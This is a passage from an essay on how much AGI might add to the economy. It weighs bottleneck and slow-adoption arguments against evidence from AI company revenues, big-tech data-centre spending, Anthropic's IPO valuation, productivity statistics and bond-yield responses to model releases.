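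The formula also assumes that workers stay where they are. If everyone in the free half of the economy moved to the other half, b would double as well, and output would rise fourfold. But moving takes time, because an accountant, for example, would have to retrain to become an electrician. *GATE* assumes by default that workers move without friction, and describes this assumption as relatively aggressive.

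### How slow is slow?

A ceiling on output doesn't show how quickly an economy would approach it, or whether it would rise as AI learned to do more. In a 2019 paper, Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that bottlenecks could restrain growth, but also that growth could explode if AI took over all of production and all of research.

Charles Jones thinks the bottlenecks will last a long time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on this essay, although Jones also says AI is probably the most transformative technology of the modern era.

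With Tonetti, he simulated two futures in which new ideas speed up automation and automation speeds up research. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with steady growth. If all machines instead improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

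In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he or she thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces the wider dispute largely to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. But the two simulations also take their pace from past data, and neither allows for a system that arrives in, say, 2030 and can suddenly do every remaining cognitive task. Their slow growth therefore results partly from assuming that nothing like AGI appears soon.

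### Growth that doesn't need workers

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) assumes AGI, meaning that computing power can do all economically valuable work. It divides this work into "bottleneck" tasks, which are essential for continued growth, and "supplementary" tasks, which aren't. In the model, the economy eventually automates all the bottleneck tasks but may leave some of the supplementary ones to people. According to Fortune (2026), this is because most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to bother replacing. Computing power would instead go to uses such as reducing existential risks.

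Output then becomes proportional to the economy's computing power plus the computing power needed to replace its workers. If replacing all workers would take 100 units, they earn half of all income when the economy has 100 units of computing power, 10% when it has 900, and 1% when it has 9,900. Labour's share approaches zero as computing power grows, even if nobody's pay falls.

A worker's wage settles at the amount that the computing power needed to do her job could earn elsewhere. If doing an accountant's job takes computing power that could earn $30,000 a year elsewhere, the accountant can't earn more than that for long. Whether people end up better or worse paid than today depends on how much computing power it takes to do their jobs.

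Restrepo's model only partly supports the case for slow growth. In it, output can't outgrow computing power for long, but computing power could grow very fast. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, describe his conclusion as a decoupling of growth from human labour. That is nearly the opposite of Jones and Tonetti's view, in which the slowest workers limit the economy.

### Slow adoption

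In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products on them, and changing how people and organisations work. Benchmarks track the inventions, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades because people and organisations change much more slowly than the technology, particularly in fields such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous.

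Electricity is their main example. Factory owners gained little by replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained workers and managers to run them.

Slow adoption delays the gains, while weak links limit their size. Delay alone wouldn't make AGI's value small. Pushing Russell's gain back by 40 years divides its present value by seven, which still leaves about $1.9 quadrillion. But for an investor or a government planning for the next ten years, a gain delayed by 40 years is almost the same as no gain.

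### Which bottlenecks would survive AGI

The obvious reply to the bottleneck argument is that an AGI could, by definition, do the remaining cognitive tasks too. If a person still has to choose the matrix, the system isn't yet an AGI. This reply seems right for desk work, where the bottleneck argument then applies mainly to AI that falls short of AGI. The argument is also a reason not to declare AGI too early.

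The warning is somewhat persuasive because people are bad at listing what their jobs involve. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives the example of preparing for a podcast. If Claude becomes better than the staff at writing questions in advance, the bottleneck shifts to asking good follow-up questions during the conversation, which nobody had thought of as a separate task. The article predicts that such bottlenecks will keep appearing for several years after AI can do its author's current tasks, but that AI will eventually overcome the last ones.

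People would still have to do physical work if AGI had no body, and most definitions don't require one. Jones and Tonetti give examples such as rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The 1.2-fold and 1.5-fold gains in the table apply to this case. An AGI could design robots for such work, but existing factories would have to build the first ones, so this bottleneck might be temporary but still last for years or decades.

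Some work may stay human because customers want a person. If such work made up 5% of the economy, output could rise 3.6-fold or 20-fold, depending on σ, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at those jobs, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Restrepo's distinction is a good answer to part of this. Jones and Tonetti list professional sport among the jobs that might never be automated, but it is hard to see how a shortage of footballers could limit steel production. Care for children and the sick is a more plausible limit on growth. As everything else got cheaper, families would spend a growing share of their income on care, and measured growth would slow even though they had plenty of everything machines could make.

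An AGI that learned a job the way a new employee does would also remove part of the adoption problem, because a company wouldn't have to rebuild its work around the machine the way the factory owners did. The company would still have to settle who is liable for mistakes, and its managers would want to see a record of good work before trusting the system with anything important.

Waiting time may be the hardest bottleneck to remove. If regulators want to know whether a drug is safe after five years of use, people have to take it for five years. An AGI could choose better drugs to test and run a thousand trials at once, so each year might bring far more cures than it does now, but the first would still be five years away.

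## What revenues, productivity figures and interest rates show so far

Acemoglu's estimate of less than 1% is for AI roughly like today's, and Russell's $13.5 quadrillion for a machine nobody has built. Current economic data therefore can't settle the disagreement directly, but they can test what each side expects in the meantime.

If AI is on its way to doing most paid work, AI companies' sales should keep multiplying and productivity growth should eventually rise above its usual range. Long-term interest rates might move years earlier, since they depend on what investors expect. If the gains are modest, sales should level off once AI has taken over the tasks where it clearly saves money.

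### Sales, and how reliable the figures are

The best sales figures come from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash*. An auditor has to check the yearly accounts in such a filing, while quarterly figures usually get a lighter review.

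OpenAI is still private, so its figures mostly come from people who won't give their names.

| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | yearly accounts in the filing |
| Anthropic's revenue, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | quarterly accounts in the amended filing |
| OpenAI's revenue, July–September 2026 | about $10 billion | unnamed source |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | unnamed sources |

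The second row comes from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and the third from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, which warns that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

The last row is the least reliable. OpenAI's annualised figure combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, so it isn't money the company has received. Press reports in September put it near $70 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, says different accounting explains part of the drop to $50 billion.

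Together, the two companies took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion. That is about 0.1% of world output and 0.2% of the world's wage bill. This revenue is tiny compared with the large estimates of AGI's value, so the case for those estimates depends on revenue growth.

Anthropic's revenue is growing very fast, but its quarterly growth slowed from about 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would match the world's $50 trillion annual wage bill in a little over four years. If the growth rate instead kept falling by two thirds each quarter, as it just did, revenue would level off at about $84 billion a year. Both projections rely on the same two growth rates, which are too little data to make either credible.

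OpenAI's revenue growth may already have stalled. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times, puts annualised revenue at the end of November at about the same level as two months earlier, and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. The report attributes this to the lacklustre debut of GPT-6.2. That model had just set records on two tests of paid work, so higher benchmark scores didn't bring in more money, at least in its first few weeks.

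Revenue can also understate the value customers get. OpenAI has cut prices aggressively, and a price cut can hold down revenue while customers get more work done for less. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, which suggests that companies already using the product wanted much more of it. However, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that five customers bring in about a quarter of revenue, so a few large buyers could quickly change the total.

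### What the spending on data centres assumes

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion. Most of the money goes on chips and data centres.

Suppose the companies spend $730 billion a year on equipment that lasts five years, and investors want a 10% return. Each year's equipment must then earn about $193 billion a year above its running costs. Once the companies own five years' worth, the total must reach about $960 billion a year. If Acemoglu's estimated 0.66% gain applied to the whole world, AI would add only about $730 billion a year to output after a decade, and the companies couldn't keep all of that. They are betting on larger gains than he expects, unless much of the equipment serves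 ordinary cloud computing.

The spending could pay off without AGI, though. $960 billion is less than 1% of world output, well below the 7% gain that Goldman Sachs forecasts. The spending is also far below the optimal level in the GATE model, so it is consistent with executives expecting gains somewhere between Acemoglu's estimate and the explosive ones, but it is evidence only of what they believe.

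The four companies can't keep increasing their investment out of their own cash for long. In the first nine months of 2026, they invested $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion from their operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish news report. A year earlier, their operations had brought in $144 billion more than they invested. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow would cover. Lenders and shareholders would have to supply the difference, and they are already nervous. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their latest results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the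 Financial Times.

Customers are paying for some of this capacity. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion in the quarter, and Microsoft's Azure grew 48%. If this growth continues as the new data centres open, the spending will look sensible even without a productivity boom.

### Why a share price can't reveal the value of AGI

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial offering on record. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it may still have to issue. It is tempting to treat a number like this as the market's estimate of what AGI is worth, but it combines several unknowns:

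company value = ordinary business + p × s × V

Here p is the chance that AGI arrives, s is the share of its value that the company keeps, and V is the total present value of AGI. Very different beliefs about p, s and V can produce the same $1.5 trillion.

| Chance of AGI (p) | Share kept (s) | Total value (V) | Ordinary business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11% | $13.5 quadrillion | nothing |
| 10% | 3.6% | $420 trillion | nothing |
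| 50% | 3% | $100 trillion | nothing |
| 0% | – | – | $75 billion in profit a year, forever, at a 5% discount rate |

The first row uses Russell's total, and the second uses the present value implied by Jones and Tonetti's 1.2-fold gain. An investor who thinks AGI is impossible could also pay $83 if she expects Anthropic to become about as profitable as today's largest technology companies.

Share prices also move too much to be a careful estimate of something so distant. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at just over $97. They later fell below $83, and by early December they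 were 45% above that level. OpenAI's valuation fell to $1.25 trillion, after the company had sought about $1.4 trillion.

This optimism had the odd effect of increasing Anthropic's reported loss. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge, mostly because notes that investors could convert into shares rose in value along with the company. Its operating loss was $693 million. OpenAI's operating loss was much larger, at $10.9 billion in the third quarter alone, according to press reports in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

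### Adoption, profits and jobs

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI in a little under five years. This seemingly slow growth is compatible with a ninefold rise in spending by Anthropic's existing customers, because a firm that drafts one letter a week with AI counts the same in the survey as one that runs hundreds of agents.

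Larger companies have expanded their use of AI faster, but with little visible effect on profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

People who expect modest gains would predict this, and I think it is the hardest finding for those who expect large gains to explain. It isn't decisive, because competition can force companies to pass their savings on to customers, in which case AI raises output without raising profit. But competition usually takes time, so the first companies to cut their costs should be able to keep the savings for a while.

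*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that AI hasn't displaced workers in general, but that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. If AI is the cause, it has begun to replace some junior workers. Neither side's forecast depends on mass unemployment by 2026, so these figures are better evidence of who loses from AI than of how large the gains will be.

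### Why productivity statistics lag

Official productivity figures divide output by the hours people work. They can miss the benefits of a new technology for years, partly because companies first have to spend time learning to use it.

Adopting AI can lower measured productivity before raising it. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce $10 million a year, and five of them spend a year connecting AI to the firm's files and rewriting its procedures. Output falls to $9.5 million, so measured productivity drops by 5%, even though the five employees' work is valuable. If output rises to $11 million the next year, measured productivity jumps, although much of the work behind the gain was done the year before. Something similar may have happened with computers. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity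 growth picked up only in the mid-1990s.

Even a real gain can be hard to see in noisy data. If annual productivity growth is typically one percentage point above or below its long-run trend for reasons unrelated to AI, an average over n years has a typical error of 1/√n points. A statistician would want the gain to be at least twice that error.

| Extra growth per year | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
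| 0.066 points (Acemoglu) | about 900 |
| 0.7 points (Aghion and Bunel) | 8 to 9 |
| 1.8 points (Anthropic's upper figure) | 1 to 2 |
| 10 points (explosive growth) | less than 1 |

The count of years begins when the gain starts, not when the technology appears. Official data could therefore confirm a boom quickly, but they could never confirm Acemoglu's estimate. They could only make larger estimates look less likely. An ordinary productivity figure today is consistent with either a small effect or a large one that hasn't started.

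### The interest-rate test

Interest rates might give an earlier signal. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so the expectation of rapid growth should push up real interest rates (rates after inflation). In the standard formula,

r = ρ + γg

r is the real rate, ρ is impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a feast later. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1.5, the rate is 4% if people expect 2% growth and 16% if they expect 10%.

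Fear of extinction should also raise real interest rates, because people have little reason to save if they don't expect to live to spend the money. Chow and colleagues found in 2023 that real rates on 30-to-50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

But low rates are weaker evidence against a chance of rapid growth than the 16% suggests. A bond that pays $1 in 30 years is worth 31 cents today at an interest rate of 4% and about 1 cent at 16%. If investors see a 10% chance that annual growth will be 10% from now on, they will pay about 28 cents, which implies a rate of only 4.35%. Even a 50% chance raises the rate to just 6.3%. The bond's price depends mostly on the future in which growth stays normal, because an extra dollar matters more to people in that future.

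The formula also predicts the level of real interest rates poorly. Long-term American real rates have been well below 4% for most of the past two decades, although growth has been near 2%. Changes in rates may therefore be a better guide, and *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies them.

In the July 2026 version of their paper, they look at how yields on US government bonds moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner. Chow and colleagues' argument predicts the opposite, that rates rise when people expect AGI sooner.

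To see whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and repeated the calculation. For the 15 trading days either side of a release, random dates produced changes this large only about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. A second method gave 8%. With 30 days either side, the figures were 13% and 15%, which most statisticians would not count as evidence of an effect, so the overall result is suggestive but not strong.

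At face value, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. The growth figure is hard to believe, because if the effects of all 30 releases had lasted, they would have removed about 1.5 points from expected growth, most of the usual 2%.

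### Other reasons for rates to fall

Several economists have replied that rates could fall even if investors expect faster growth. Caleb Maresca's model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), drops the assumption that everyone benefits from the gains. If AI enriches shareholders and threatens other people's wages, demand for safe bonds can rise while the economy booms. In his baseline case, growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return on shares over bonds rises from 6% to over 20%.

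Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result. In its model, people compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, which raises interest rates. Since one economist can predict either higher or lower rates by changing who receives the gains from AI, the direction of rates alone can't show what investors expect.

The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, offers another explanation. Faster growth would bring the American government more tax revenue and make its debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield on it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open-weight ones. Because anyone can run an open-weight model, this fits the idea that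 the distribution of the gains matters. However, there have been few open-weight releases to study.

Investors also have little to gain from correcting the market. Someone who expects AGI in ten years could bet on higher interest rates, but by the time the bet paid off she would be either dead or so rich that she hardly needed the money, so she might do better to spend more now.

### What economists expect

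Economists have generally been less willing than AI researchers to predict that transformative AI is near, or that it would speed up growth dramatically. Their opinion is some evidence that gains will be modest, but it is not independent evidence, because they are looking at the same statistics as everyone else, which show little effect so far. A growth forecast also depends on what kind of AI the forecaster has in mind. An economist who expects 2.5% growth may doubt that AGI is coming soon, or may expect it soon but think that bottlenecks will limit growth.

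Company spending implies more optimism. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model in which Wachter and Wachter infer from technology firms' capital spending and industry forecasts that expected GDP growth is high but very uncertain. That inference assumes the firms are investing sensibly, and people disagree about whether they are.

### Readings that would favour one side

Indicators are most useful in pairs, because almost any single one is ambiguous. Slow productivity growth is weak evidence against large gains from AI while 22% of firms use it, since slow adoption could be the cause. If most firms used AI intensively for five years and productivity growth stayed within half a percentage point of its old trend, slow adoption would no longer be a good explanation, and the modest estimates would look right for the kind of AI those firms used.

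If productivity growth rose by two percentage points or more and stayed there for three years, that would be very hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's estimate. It would be stronger evidence against the estimate if the rise began in the industries that use AI most. It wouldn't show that explosive growth was about to begin, since the computer boom of the 1990s faded.

The answer will come sooner from sales. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue doubles in each of the next two years, it will pass $400 billion a year by late 2028, and AI use will have spread well beyond programming and customer service. If revenue settles below $200 billion while prices hold steady, the companies building data centres will probably have to cut back. If it levels off during a price war, the result will be harder to interpret, and analysts will need figures on how much work customers are getting done.

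The return on shares matters as much as the interest rate itself. Chow and colleagues argue that safe rates will rise as AGI approaches, while Maresca's newer model predicts that they will fall and that shareholders will demand much higher returns. If growth does accelerate, it will become clear which prediction was right, but by then the growth itself will be enough evidence that AI is transforming the economy.
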